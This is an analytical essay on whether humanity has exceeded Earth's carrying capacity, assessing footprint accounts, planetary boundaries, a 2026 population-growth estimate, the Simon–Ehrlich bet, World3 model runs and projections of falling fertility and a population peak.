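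But Blomqvist and colleagues are right that the number of Earths depends partly on that assumption, which matters to anyone who wants to derive a population limit from the number. Global Footprint Network adds up the yearly deficits since the 1970s into an "ecological debt" equal to 20.6 years of the Earth's regeneration. If the deficits are all carbon, the debt is mostly carbon dioxide already in the air and the ocean, and it is very weak evidence about whether people are short of land to feed themselves.

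Of the animal cases, the closest parallel is therefore the bacteria that poisoned their own flask, rather than the reindeer. The bacteria used up the liquid's capacity to absorb acid, and people are using up the capacity of the air and oceans to absorb carbon dioxide without harmful changes. But the bacteria couldn't feed without releasing acid, while people can get energy from sources that release little carbon dioxide, such as wind. On the 2026 figures, if people's energy produced no carbon dioxide and took up no extra land, Earth could support about 12 billion people at today's average level of consumption. This is an optimistic bound because it assumes harvests would stay as high without fossil fuels.

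### Planetary boundaries

Another widely cited measure covers more than carbon. In 2009 Johan Rockström and other scientists named nine processes that keep the planet in the stable state in which farming and cities developed, and proposed numerical limits for seven of them. Scientists have since added limits for the other two. Sakschewski and Rockström (2025) explain in *Planetary Health Check 2025* that scientists track each process with one or two measurements, called control variables. One of those for climate change is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, which has a limit of 350 parts per million. The concentration was about 280 before industrialization and is now 426.

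The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research found in its *Planetary Health Check* of September 2026 that people had crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries. Four are in the high-risk zone, according to Sangomla's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (2026): climate change, the loss of species and ecosystems, the flow of nitrogen and phosphorus (mainly from fertiliser), and synthetic substances such as plastics. The other three, changes to land, fresh water and the acidity of the ocean, are in a zone of increasing risk. The two boundaries that people have not crossed are for aerosols (fine particles in the air) and damage to the ozone layer. They are also the only two that have improved over the past decade, according to We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026).

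Scientists set the boundaries by comparison with pre-industrial conditions, placing them where the risk of leaving those conditions begins to rise. They did not try to find the point at which the Earth could no longer feed its people, and none of the control variables is a number of people, so a crossed boundary isn't a population limit. The scientist Katherine Richardson compared a crossed boundary to high blood pressure, which makes a heart attack more likely but does not guarantee one (Thompson, 2026, *9 ‘boundaries’ keep Earth livable. We’ve breached 7 of them*).

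The history of two of the boundaries shows how loosely they are tied to population size. In 1987, when the world had about 5 billion people, carbon dioxide passed 350 parts per million, and it has kept rising. That same year, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which has since begun to recover. The population grew by more than 3 billion over the same period, so the difference between the two outcomes came from what people emitted.

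Seven crossed boundaries are still good evidence that people are degrading their environment. If heat or the loss of pollinating insects cuts future harvests, Y will fall, and K with it, but the boundaries don't measure by how much.

### A capacity read from population growth

*Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity* (Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues, March 2026) appears to avoid all these difficulties. It estimates K from population counts alone, as an ecologist would for a herd, and makes no assumptions about diet or technology.

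For each year from 1800 to 2023, they calculated the growth rate, r, as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the following year's population to that year's. They then plotted r against population size, N, and fitted straight lines.

| Years | As the population grew, its growth rate | Change in r per extra billion people | Variation that the line explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1949 | rose | +0.0033 to +0.0046 | 49% |
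| 1950–1961 | showed no clear pattern | – | – |
| 1962–2023 | fell | −0.0025 to −0.0023 | 95% |

The early phase of human population growth has been called "facilitation", on the theory that more people brought better technology and living conditions, which made the population grow faster still. The growth rate peaked in 1962–63 at a little over 2 per cent a year and has fallen since.

The straight line after 1962 is the same yearly logistic equation that ecologists fit to herds, r = a + bN, where r is the growth rate and N is the population in billions. The intercept, a, is the growth rate at which the line meets a population of zero, and b is the slope. Growth stops when r is zero, at N = −a/b. With an intercept of about 0.0285 and a slope of about −0.0024, that is 11.9 billion people. Allowing for uncertainty in the line, Bradshaw and colleagues estimate between 11.7 and 12.4 billion.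 They call this a maximum and don't regard it as sustainable, because people would reach it only by running down fossil fuels and other stocks.

They expect the population to reach this ceiling between 2067 and 2076, but those dates do not follow from their equation. Logistic growth slows near K, and starting from 8.1 billion in 2023, their equation gives about 10.6 billion in 2070. The published dates are close to those one would get if the population kept growing at roughly today's rate until it reached the ceiling.

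A more serious problem is that the same method produces a ceiling even where there is none. If a population starts at 3.2 billion and adds exactly 80 million people every year for 60 years, with nothing to limit it, its growth rate falls from 2.5 to 1 per cent, only because 80 million is a smaller share of a larger total. A straight line fitted to that rate against the population explains about 95 per cent of the variation and reaches zero at about 11 billion.

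The real population has behaved much like this imaginary one. It rose from 3.1 billion in 1962 to 8.1 billion in 2023, an average of about 80 million people a year. The yearly increase has dropped to about 70 million since the early 2010s, but a good straight-line fit with a K of 11 or 12 billion isn't evidence that a limit is slowing growth.

### Where the 2.5 billion comes from

The claim in the paper's title rests on a lower figure, a sustainable population of about 2.5 billion, which is less than a third of the number of people alive today. Bradshaw and colleagues estimated it in two ways.

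According to the paper's abstract, the model fitted to the facilitation phase predicts a maximum population of about 2.5 billion. The method used for the later years, which finds the population at which the fitted line gives zero growth, can't produce that number, because the line before 1950 slopes upwards and gives zero growth at a population of roughly zero. The methods section instead describes finding the fastest growth in the facilitation phase, 0.011 in 1929–30, and taking the population at that point, given as 2.47 billion. But only about 2.1 billion people were alive in 1930, and the world did not have 2.5 billion until about 1950. The number may have been read from the fitted line, which would reach 0.011 near 2.5 billion if its slope were about 0.0043.

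It is hard to see why the population at which growth was fastest should be the number the Earth can sustain. In the logistic equation, the growth rate per person is highest when the population is tiny. If extra people help at first and crowd one another later, the rate is highest where the two effects balance, which is still well below carrying capacity. The growth of the 1920s can also be explained by improving public health and falling child mortality.

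The other calculation uses the footprint. People were using 1.7 Earths, and Bradshaw and colleagues, who include Wackernagel, set a target of 0.5. Dividing 1.7 by 0.5 gives 3.4, and 8 billion divided by 3.4 is 2.35 billion. The result depends on the target, and a target of one whole Earth would give 4.7 billion. The calculation also has the footprint's weaknesses, including its dependence on carbon.

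### Scarcity or smaller families

The ecologist Phillip Haubrock published a comment on the paper in the same journal. Bradshaw and colleagues answered him in July 2026 with *Reply to comment on 'Global human population has surpassed Earth's sustainable carrying capacity'*, which divides his criticism into seven points. The most important is that population growth would have slowed anyway because of the demographic transition, the change from high to low death and birth rates. Families in one country after another have chosen to have fewer children, which can happen without any shortage.

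Bradshaw and colleagues replied that the transition is a description, not a cause, and follows no fixed rule. They cite the Indian state of Kerala, where women averaged about 1.8 children by 1991 despite modest incomes. In Saudi Arabia, which was far richer, the average between 1980 and 2000 was 5.8, so income alone does not determine family size.

That is true, but it doesn't support their argument. They attribute Kerala's small families to education, public health services and the empowerment of women, none of which is a sign that Kerala was running out of resources. Saudi families were large even though Saudi Arabia is one of the driest countries in the world.

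Their own data also suggest that scarcity did not cause the slowdown in human population growth. When crowding slows the growth of a herd, the young usually die in greater numbers, as Caughley's thar did, or underfed females stop breeding, as on Rum. Human life expectancy kept rising as population growth slowed, so the slowdown came entirely from fewer births. Births fell earlier and faster in the richer regions, where parents could most easily have fed another child. Growth slowed last in sub-Saharan Africa, the poorest region, in about 2010. If scarcity were the cause, we should expect growth to have slowed first in the poorest regions.

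The regional estimates of K look odd for the same reason. Haubrock objected that the world total hides local differences, and Bradshaw and colleagues answered that their separate estimates for seven regions add up to between 10.9 and 14.9 billion, close to the global figure. But the largest is for sub-Saharan Africa, at 3.2 to 5.2 billion people, compared with 1.0 to 1.5 billion for Europe and North America together. Sub-Saharan Africa now has about 1.2 billion people and some of the lowest crop yields in the world. Its estimated K is high because its birth rate has only recently begun to fall, and does not measure what its land can grow.

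Bradshaw and colleagues have a better answer, that crowding can affect births without hunger, perhaps through the cost of raising children, the risk of conflict, or people's sense that the world is full. *Pathways of Density Dependence and Natural Selection in Modern Humans* is similarly broad, counting changes in when and how often people have children alongside poor nutrition, disease, toxins and violence. Some of this is plausible, since couples in expensive cities may well put off having children because they can't afford a bigger home. But if every reason for having a smaller family counts as an effect of population size, finding such an effect isn't evidence that resources are short.

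There is a rough way to tell whether population pressure or something like education is driving births down. *Two universal pathways in demographic transition* starts from the number of births per 1,000 people each year, multiplied by life expectancy. In a population that presses against its limit, longer lives leave less room for newcomers, so births should fall just enough to keep the product steady. If something like education is the cause, the product can change. In the mid-1960s the world had about 35 births per 1,000 people and a life expectancy of about 52, for a product of roughly 1,800. It now has about 17 births and a life expectancy of 73, for a product of roughly 1,200. That suggests population pressure was not the main cause of the fall in births, although the test suits a population already at its limit better than one still approaching it.

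In their reply, Bradshaw and colleagues deny having argued that slower growth means humanity has exceeded carrying capacity. They say they found an abrupt change in the relationship between population growth and population size that needs explaining. The title of an earlier version from 2024, *Global human population ended self-facilitation in the 1950s*, describes this much more modest claim well, unlike the published title.

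Bradshaw and colleagues conceded some of Haubrock's other points. They had reported that global temperature, emissions and the ecological footprint all rose closely with population after 1962, and that population explained more of the rise than energy use per person did. Haubrock pointed out that any two things that rise over the same decades will seem connected. Bradshaw and colleagues agreed, and now offer these correlations only as supporting evidence. They also agreed that a "sustainable" capacity depends on value judgements about consumption, fairness and acceptable risk. But they called the choice of footprint target inconsequential, since any target below one Earth implies that there are already too many people. That follows only because humanity's footprint is already estimated at more than one Earth, so their calculation adds nothing to the footprint estimate.

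Haubrock also thought they had emphasised population over institutions and technology. Their reply to this is stronger, because they cite a large body of research that separates the effects of population, wealth and technology, and finds that emissions rise almost in proportion to population when the other two are held constant. More people do speed up the damage, which is a reason to welcome slower growth, but this doesn't establish how many people are too many.

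Growth rates would be a poor guide to overshoot even if the statistics were sound. The St. Matthew herd was still growing fast while it destroyed its winter food. For the same reason, the long fall in child deaths and extreme poverty, which Bradshaw and colleagues acknowledge, does not prove that humanity is within its limits.

### Drawdown and excess numbers

Premise 3 could mean that people are using up resources they can't replace, or that there are more people than the Earth could support no matter how they lived. Writers on overshoot often switch between these meanings without saying so.

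Premise 3 is true as a claim about drawdown. People are burning fossil fuels far faster than they form, and the carbon dioxide is accumulating in the air and acidifying the sea. The evidence for this comes from direct measurement and doesn't depend on footprint calculations. Humanity is in overshoot in the sense that 8.3 billion people can't sustain present levels of consumption indefinitely with present technology.

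The claim that Earth already has more people than it can sustain is unproven. Published estimates of Earth's carrying capacity fall both above and below the present population. The measured excess in humanity's ecological footprint comes from carbon, which people can cut by changing their energy supply as well as by reducing their numbers. Bradshaw and colleagues' estimate of 2.5 billion depends on a doubtful reading of growth rates and a target they chose.

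No one has shown that the current population is safe, either. Cropland accounts that don't measure soil loss can't show that the soil will last. Farmers have crossed the boundary for nitrogen and phosphorus largely by spreading the fertiliser that feeds several billion people, so returning within it could reduce harvests unless they waste much less fertiliser. Catton made a similar point about modern harvests.

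The argument for a dieback therefore has to start from drawdown, but drawdown would lead to mass deaths only if people neither replaced fossil fuels nor managed with less before the damage cut their harvests.

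## Whether technology removes limits or postpones them

People can escape overshoot without mass deaths if they find replacements for what they are using up. A better crop or a new source of energy raises the yield, Y, and therefore the carrying capacity, K, in the equation K = Y/c. The increase can be permanent if the new method runs on sunlight or rain, but not if it uses up a finite stock.

### Farmers who work harder when they have to

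Malthus thought population had to adjust to the food supply. The Danish economist Ester Boserup, in *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* (1965), argued that the food supply also adjusts to population, and that farmers seldom change their methods until population growth forces them to.

Where land is plentiful, farmers can burn a patch of forest, crop it for a year or two, and leave it for 20 years while trees restore the soil. This takes very little work. As the population grows, farmers return to each patch sooner. Bushes and grass replace the trees, weeds spread, and people have to hoe, plough and manure. Anthroecology's *Think like a farmer* explains that total output rises but output per hour of labour falls, so farmers have no reason to change until they are short of land.

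Cropping land more often can greatly increase the food it produces. If farmers switch from cropping a plot two years out of every 22 to cropping it every year, they get 11 times as many harvests. Even if each harvest is half the size, the land produces five and a half times as much food.

Machakos, a dry and hilly district of Kenya, is the best-known case in Boserup's favour. In the 1930s colonial officials thought its people were ruining their land. By 1990 the population had grown more than fivefold, but Mary Tiffen, Michael Mortimore and Francis Gichuki reported in *More People, Less Erosion* (1994) that farmers had terraced the hillsides, output per person had risen, and erosion had slowed. Having a market for their crops in nearby Nairobi helped.

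Boserup's argument is a good reason not to treat K as a fixed number. But it doesn't show that farmers always respond in time, and once they crop every field every year, they have no fallow left to shorten and need larger harvests from each field.

### Simon, Ehrlich and the price of metals

The American economist Julian Simon extended the argument from farmland to all resources in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981). When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, which rewards anyone who finds more of it, uses less of it or invents a substitute. People want what a material does more than the material itself. Telephone companies, for example, needed copper to carry calls until glass fibre did the job better. Simon concluded that human ingenuity was the resource that mattered and that more people meant more of it.

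In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had written in 1968 that "in the 1970s hundreds of millions of people will starve to death", to a bet on the price of raw materials. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after allowing for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would. World population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07.

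*Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) followed the price of the same five metals from 1900 to 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won most such bets, and by a wide margin. The terms also favoured Ehrlich in one respect. Simon could win at most $1,000, because a price can't fall by more than 100 per cent, but his possible losses were unlimited, because a price can rise without limit.

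Simon therefore had some luck with his decade. The price of tin, for example, fell partly because a cartel of governments that had been propping it up ran out of money in 1985. But winning most of the ten-year bets wouldn't prove Ehrlich right about growing scarcity. If a price rose slowly for many years and then dropped sharply, he would win most of the bets, even though the price could end where it began.

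Metals were also a poor choice for testing whether humanity is in overshoot. People can melt down copper and reuse it, but they can burn oil only once. Prices also reflect only what people pay for. In the 1980s nobody paid to emit carbon dioxide, so no price could have reflected its buildup in the atmosphere.

In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet, on 15 trends including global temperature, carbon dioxide and cropland per person. Simon declined because he wanted to bet on human welfare. Bet On It's *Truth Serum* quotes a later review that found he would have won clearly on his preferred measures. Life expectancy rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 72.6 in 2018, and calorie supply per person also rose.

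Each man had picked indicators that suited his case. Ehrlich's mostly tracked stocks, while Simon's tracked how well people were living, which can keep improving while stocks are drawn down. The reindeer of St. Matthew, for example, were fat in 1957, before their population collapsed. Fish consumption is a better example for Simon. It rose by 7 per cent per person between 1994 and 2004 because fish farms grew while the wild catch did not. Farmed fish replaced a stock that was under strain, although some farms feed their fish on wild ones.

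### Fertiliser from the air

The strongest evidence that people can raise their own carrying capacity is nitrogen fertiliser. Crops need nitrogen, but they can't use the nitrogen gas that makes up most of the air. In the early twentieth century the German chemist Fritz Haber found a way to combine this gas with hydrogen to make ammonia, and Carl Bosch turned this into an industrial process.

Erisman et al. (2008) estimated that synthetic nitrogen fertiliser fed 44 per cent of the world's people in 2000 and 48 per cent in 2008. Our World in Data puts today's share at just under half, which would be about 4 billion people, but this is an approximation based on the 2008 work, not a new measurement.

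The estimate that nitrogen fertiliser feeds about half of humanity depends on assumptions about farming and diet. Erisman's team assumed that without extra nitrogen, other improvements would have raised farm productivity by only 20 per cent between 1950 and 2000. The estimate also assumes that people keep their current diets. Half of today's grain harvest would be enough for 7.5 billion people if they ate mostly grain and fed almost none of it to animals. Losing the fertiliser would be a disaster, but it would not necessarily starve half of humanity.

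Fertiliser raised yields together with new crop varieties, irrigation and machinery, as Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* points out. The world's farmers harvested about 1.4 tonnes of cereals per hectare in 1961 and now harvest about 4.2. The population has grown by more than 5 billion since then, but farmers have fed it with only slightly more land under cereals, and the famines Ehrlich predicted did not come. *Stuff of Progress, Pt. 1*, published by HumanProgress, a website that campaigns for optimism about human progress, credits this to agricultural chemistry rather than luck.

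Crop yields are still rising on average, but not everywhere. In 2012 Deepak Ray and colleagues found that yields had stagnated, fallen or never improved on 24 to 39 per cent of the land growing maize, rice, wheat and soybeans.

### How much of the gain is phantom

Catton countered that most modern farming adds only phantom carrying capacity, which lasts only as long as the fuel it depends on. In his and Rees's view, technology that runs on fossil fuel makes overshoot worse, because it lets the population grow further beyond what the land can feed permanently.

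Whether they are right depends on the technology. Some innovations run on flows, some on stocks, and most on a mixture.

| Innovation | Flow it uses | Stock it uses | Could people do without the stock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter fallows, terraces | Sunlight, rain | Soil, if it washes away | Yes, if they look after the soil |
| Nitrogen fertiliser | Nitrogen from the air, which returns there | Natural gas and coal, for hydrogen and heat | Yes, at a higher cost |
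| Phosphate fertiliser | Almost none | Phosphate rock | Only by recycling |
| Deep wells for irrigation | The rain that refills the aquifer | Water stored over centuries | Often not, at present harvests |
| Solar and wind power | Sunlight, wind | Metals, and the fuel burned to make the equipment | Largely, with recycling and clean factories |

Almost all of the hydrogen in nitrogen fertiliser comes from natural gas or coal, but it can also come from water. The world makes roughly 185 million tonnes of ammonia a year, about 70 per cent of it for fertiliser. Making a tonne with hydrogen that electricity has split from water takes around 10 megawatt-hours, so replacing the whole supply would take about 1,850 terawatt-hours a year. Solar panels alone generated 2,131 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to the energy think tank Ember. People already use that electricity, so factories would need new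 panels, and the ammonia would cost more. The capacity to feed the 4 billion people who depend on this fertiliser is therefore phantom only if nobody builds the replacement.

Solar and wind power are growing quickly. In 2024 solar supplied 6.9 per cent of the world's electricity and wind 8.1 per cent, and solar output had doubled in three years. But electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, and fossil fuel consumption reached a record that year. Berndt Warm (2026), in *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, puts renewables at around 17 per cent of all energy and notes that they have mostly added to fossil fuels rather than replaced them. He suspects they are only a "range extender", since people use fossil fuels to make them.

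He is right that they have replaced little fuel so far, but he is probably wrong to suspect that they are range extenders. In most places, a solar panel generates within about a year as much energy as was used to make it, and it lasts for 25 years or more. One generation of panels could therefore supply the energy to make the next many times over. The harder problems are storing power, running ships, steelworks and cement kilns without fuel, and doing all of it fast enough.

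Groundwater fits Catton's description much better. Much of the grain and beef of the American High Plains depends on water from an aquifer that filled over thousands of years. In 2013 David Steward and colleagues estimated that farmers in Kansas had pumped out 30 per cent of their part of the aquifer and would take another 39 per cent within 50 years. Rain replaces only 15 per cent of what they pump, so they would have to cut their use by 85 per cent to stop draining it. Once drained, the aquifer would need 500 to 1,300 years to refill.

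Groundwater trends elsewhere are mixed. In 2024 Scott Jasechko and colleagues published measurements from 170,000 wells in about 1,700 aquifers. In 30 per cent of the aquifers, water levels had fallen faster since 2000 than in the 1980s and 1990s. In some places the decline had reversed after governments restricted pumping or brought in water from rivers.

Phosphorus has no substitute, because every living cell needs it. In 2009 Dana Cordell and colleagues warned that production might peak in about 2030. The following year a new assessment, mostly of deposits in Morocco and Western Sahara, roughly quadrupled the known reserves. The US Geological Survey now lists reserves of 74 billion tonnes of phosphate rock, enough for about 300 years at the 2024 mining rate of about 240 million tonnes. The increase is the kind of surprise Simon expected, but the supply is still finite. The main room for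 improvement is in reducing waste, since only about a fifth of the phosphorus mined for farming ends up in food.

### World3 and its collapsing futures

Considering technologies one at a time leaves out how they interact. An energy source that removes one shortage may speed up growth until people reach another limit. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led by Dennis Meadows, built a computer model called World3 to study such interactions. The Club of Rome, an informal group interested in global problems, sponsored the work, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and others, described the results.

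World3 covers the years 1900 to 2100 and has five parts: population, farming, industrial capital, non-renewable resources and pollution. Two feedback loops drive growth. A larger population has more children, and more factories produce more goods, some of which go into building factories. Other loops limit growth. As resources run down, industry has to spend more of its capital on extracting them, which leaves less for farms, health care and new factories. Pollution shortens lives and cuts harvests, and hunger raises the death rate.

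These loops restrain growth only after a delay. A baby takes about 15 years to become a possible parent, so a population can keep growing for up to 70 years after couples start having only two children. Some pollutants take 20 years to make people ill. Growth therefore continues past the limit, as in Hutchinson's delayed logistic equation. In World3, the damage done in the meantime also lowers the limit.

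In the standard run, with no new policies, resources run short and industry, food and population all fall steeply in the twenty-first century. The team then added technologies, starting in 1975:

| What the team assumed | What ended growth |
|---|---|
| Twice the resources, with recycling that cuts the need for new materials to a quarter | Pollution |
| The same, and a quarter as much pollution per unit of output | Food, once good land ran out |
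| The same, and doubled crop yields | Pollution, because industry had quadrupled |
| Resource and pollution measures, and perfect birth control, without the doubled yields | Food, about 20 years later |
| All of these together | Eroded land, scarce resources and pollution at about the same time, before 2100 |

Such generous assumptions added so little time because growth is exponential. The standard run began with enough resources for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use, but they would last only 60 years if use grew by 4 per cent a year. Doubling the supply would add just 16 more. Cutting pollution per unit of output to a quarter lets output double twice before pollution returns to its original level, which takes 40 years at 3.5 per cent growth.

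The model avoided a collapse only in runs where both population and industrial capital stopped growing. Stopping population growth alone was not enough, because industry kept expanding until it had used up its resources.

The report also gave a real example, whaling. Whalers met each shortage with more powerful ships, which only depleted the stocks faster, and then moved on to the next species. The Meadows team expected this to end in the extinction of both whales and whalers. That did not happen, because governments agreed in 1982 to stop commercial whaling and people had by then found other oils.

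### The case against World3

Economists objected at once that World3 has no prices. Robert Solow argued that as a resource became scarce, its price would rise and industry would switch to something else, and that governments would tax pollution. World3 can't represent this switching because it combines coal, iron, diamonds and every other non-renewable material into one generic resource, so it leaves out the process Simon's argument depends on. Herrington, in *Update to limits to growth* (2021), replied that real prices don't include the full cost of pollution either, and that fossil fuel subsidies, broadly defined, came to 6.4 per cent of the world's output. This reply is good on pollution but weak on metals, because industry does buy metals at market prices.

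A more damaging criticism came from a University of Sussex group in *Models of Doom* (1973). The MIT team had let industry grow every year but introduced most technological improvements in a single step, in the model's 1975. When the Sussex group let technology improve every year in parts of the model where it had not, they could postpone the collapse indefinitely. The result depends on whether technology improves faster than industry grows, and nobody in 1972 had good evidence about that. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) similarly argues that the choice of scenarios made every path that included growth end in collapse.

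The model's inputs are also uncertain. The *American Scientist* columnist Brian Hayes rewrote World3 line by line. In "Computation and the Human Predicament" (2012), he counted about 150 equations and more than 400 constants and starting values, with no statistical analysis of their errors. He agreed that growth can't go on forever but thought the model was "more a polemical tool than a scientific instrument".

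Defenders of World3 answer that the details hardly matter because nearly every run collapses, as *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) reports. But all those runs share one structure, so if it omits something, such as a switch from fossil fuels to solar energy, every run omits it.

The team never claimed to predict dates, and said the model was valid only up to the point where growth stops. The model is therefore good evidence that a one-off improvement can't keep up with continuing growth, but much weaker evidence that the world will collapse.

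### How World3 compares with the record

Researchers can now compare the model with half a century of data. Between 2008 and 2014, Graham Turner found that the world was following the standard run most closely. Herrington compared four scenarios from the 2004 version of World3 with real figures for ten variables, including population, food, industrial output and pollution. She counted how often each scenario was the closest match, allowing ties.

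| Scenario | Assumptions | What happens | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive technology | Double resources and 4 per cent technical progress a year | Decline, but no collapse | 7 |
| Business as usual 2 | Double resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Business as usual | Historical averages | Collapse from resource depletion | 4 |
| Stabilised world | New technology and an end to growth | No decline | 3 |

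The scenario that best matched the data in Herrington's study had no collapse, though journalists often reported the study as confirming one. The counts of matches were also close, and Herrington warned that one more year of data could change them, because the scenarios hardly differ before 2020. She had adjusted several of the real data series to equal the model's values in 1990, which made it fairly easy for their levels to match over the following decades.

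The scenarios' food projections fail the harder test of matching the direction of change. By the end of her data, food per person was already falling in all four scenarios, while the real supply was rising. No scenario came within her margin of error for food, and food shortages are what raise the death rate in much of the model.

Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, used a computer to adjust 35 of the model's constants until its output matched eight data series, covering up to 50 years, as closely as possible. In the recalibrated model, resource depletion again caused a collapse, which they estimated would start between 2024 and 2030.

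The collapse date from Nebel and colleagues' recalibration of World3 deserves little trust. Recalibrating the model cut the overall error by 18 per cent but worsened the fit for food and resources, which are central to this kind of collapse. One fitted constant puts 102 per cent of working-age people in the labour force. The largest reported change lengthened the life of factories from 2 years to 15, although the original World3 already used 14. The starting stock of resources largely determines the date of the collapse, and the fitting procedure gave different values for that stock depending on where it started. Nebel and colleagues say that the timing of the peak can't be relied on.

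Warm ran their version of the model, and it projected that industrial output would slump by 2025. That didn't happen, so he raised the starting resources by about a fifth to match the number of vehicles that factories had made, which moved the peak later. He still believes the world is close to its peak, but he changed only one constant to fit one product, and he admits that the vehicle data aren't enough to distinguish between the three resource totals he tried.

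Industry has kept growing since. *Global Industrial Production Picked Up in 2026Q1* (Gweder and Silungwe, 2026), written for the International Monetary Fund, reports that output rose by 0.5 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. S&P Global's *Global PMI shows sustained manufacturing growth surge, but future optimism fades* (2026) reports that the second quarter was the strongest for the world's factories since 2021. The predicted window runs until 2030, and growing output doesn't show that stocks are holding up. But a forecast should lose some credibility if its date is moved later each time it passes.

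### What innovation has to achieve

Innovation can keep a stock from running out without ending its use at once. Suppose a stock would last R years at today's rate of use. If use falls by a fixed percentage each year, the stock will never run out, provided that the percentage is at least 1/R. For example, a stock that would last 100 years lasts forever if use falls by 1 per cent a year. When demand is growing, technology has to offset that growth as well.

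Phosphate rock reserves would last about 300 years at the current rate of use, and they would never run out if use fell by only a third of 1 per cent a year. Cutting waste could keep use falling that fast for a long time, but farmers would eventually have to recycle nearly all the phosphorus they use.

The atmosphere is a much harder limit for technology to overcome. The Global Carbon Project estimates that, from the start of 2026, people could emit carbon dioxide at the current rate for about 25 more years before warming was likely to pass 2 degrees Celsius. Staying within that budget would require emissions to fall by 4 per cent a year, starting immediately. If the world economy also grows by 3 per cent a year, emissions per unit of output must fall by about 7 per cent a year, several times faster than they have so far. Governments chose the 2-degree limit, and nothing suggests that billions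 would die as soon as warming passed it. But the longer emissions stay high, the more heat and drought will reduce the harvests that fertiliser has raised.

Replacements also have to arrive while enough of the old supply remains to help build them, and they must not simply move the strain to another resource. Solar power does well on both counts for now. But solar-powered pumps may move the strain to water supplies, because once a farmer owns the panels, pumping another litre costs almost nothing.

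Simon's mechanism works only if people pay for the resource that is running out. A Kansas farmer pays for the well and the energy to pump the water, but usually not for the water itself. Pumping costs rise as the water level falls, so scarcity does eventually raise the farmer's costs, but by then much of the water is gone.

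## Whether falling birth rates and foresight prevent a crash

People can also get out of overshoot by having fewer children, whereas animals have fewer young only when they are short of food. The reindeer on St. Matthew Island were fat in 1957, and their numbers were growing by a third a year. Well-fed people, by contrast, have had smaller families than their hungrier ancestors. If that continues, the human population will peak and shrink without a crash, although perhaps too late to save the resources that people are using up now.

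### Why families became smaller

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at today's birth rates for each age. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, put the world average at about 5 in 1950 and a little above 2 today. A generation replaces itself at about 2.1 where few children die and at about 2.2 worldwide, because more girls in poor countries die before they can become mothers.

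In the demographic transition, death rates usually fall before birth rates. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2026), in *Demographic Transitions*, estimate when each decline began and ended in countries around the world. Britain's death rate started to fall in about 1793 and its birth rate in about 1884, so for almost a century the gap between them widened and the population grew fast. Later transitions were much quicker. Those in which the birth rate began to fall before 1870 took more than 150 years, while those that began between 1960 and 1990 took about 35.

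Economists have several explanations for falling birth rates. When most children survive, parents need fewer births to raise the family they want. Schooling makes each child more expensive, and a woman who can earn a wage gives up more income by staying at home. Contraception made small families easier to plan. Gobbi, Hannusch and Rossi conclude that no single factor explains the decline in every country, or even all of the decline in one country.

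People also seem to have copied their neighbours. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner found that income per person was a poor predictor of when a country's birth rate would start to fall. Their model predicted this much better when they included the number of countries where the fall had already begun, and slightly better again when they gave separate weight to countries close in both distance and language. That number always rises with time, so it may partly reflect the spread of modern contraception. Either way, the spread of ideas and techniques looks like a more likely cause than a shortage of food.

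Some governments used force. In the 1970s China's "Later, Longer, Fewer" campaign pressed couples to marry late and have no more than two or three children. Fertility fell from 6 to about 2.75 births per woman before the one-child policy began. In a study described in the Sex, Drugs and Economics blog post *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026), Kimberly Babiarz and colleagues attribute a little under a third of the decline to the campaign. They also link the campaign to the deaths of about 180,000 girls through neglect or possibly infanticide.

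The link between wealth and small families is now weakening. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, find that fertility is falling fastest in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. They expect the better-off in each country to end up with more children than the poor. This resembles a herd, where the worst-fed animals have the fewest young, but most poor women today eat better and live longer than their mothers did. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick conjecture that modern life itself makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none.

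### When the population may peak

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, still its latest projection, puts the chance that world population will peak this century at 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier.

Other groups expect an earlier peak. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, published a forecast in 2020, which MoneyWeek reports in *How the dearth of babies will affect the global economy*. In November 2026, the research institute IIASA, near Vienna, extended its projections to 2300. Its *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) does not give the size of the peak, but its other figures imply a little over 10 billion. According to Aris's *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026), Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the lowest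 and earliest peak.

| Projection | Peak population | Date of peak |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations, 2024 | 10.3 billion | Mid-2080s |
| IIASA central scenario, 2026 | A little over 10 billion | About 2080 |
| IHME, 2020 | 9.7 billion | 2064 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026 | About 9 billion | About 2056 |

The projections differ mainly in how fast they expect fertility to fall and whether they expect very low rates to recover. The UN expects some recovery, but recent evidence is against it. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) finds that 55 countries and territories had fertility below 1.5 by 2006. Fertility later rose by at least 0.2 in 40 of them, but it has since dropped back below 1.5 in 32 of those. Aris also reports that 37 countries recently recorded 9.3 per cent fewer births than the UN had projected. The UN's figure is therefore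 probably too high, though its record is good. Its 1990 projection of 8.5 billion people for 2025 was less than 4 per cent too high.

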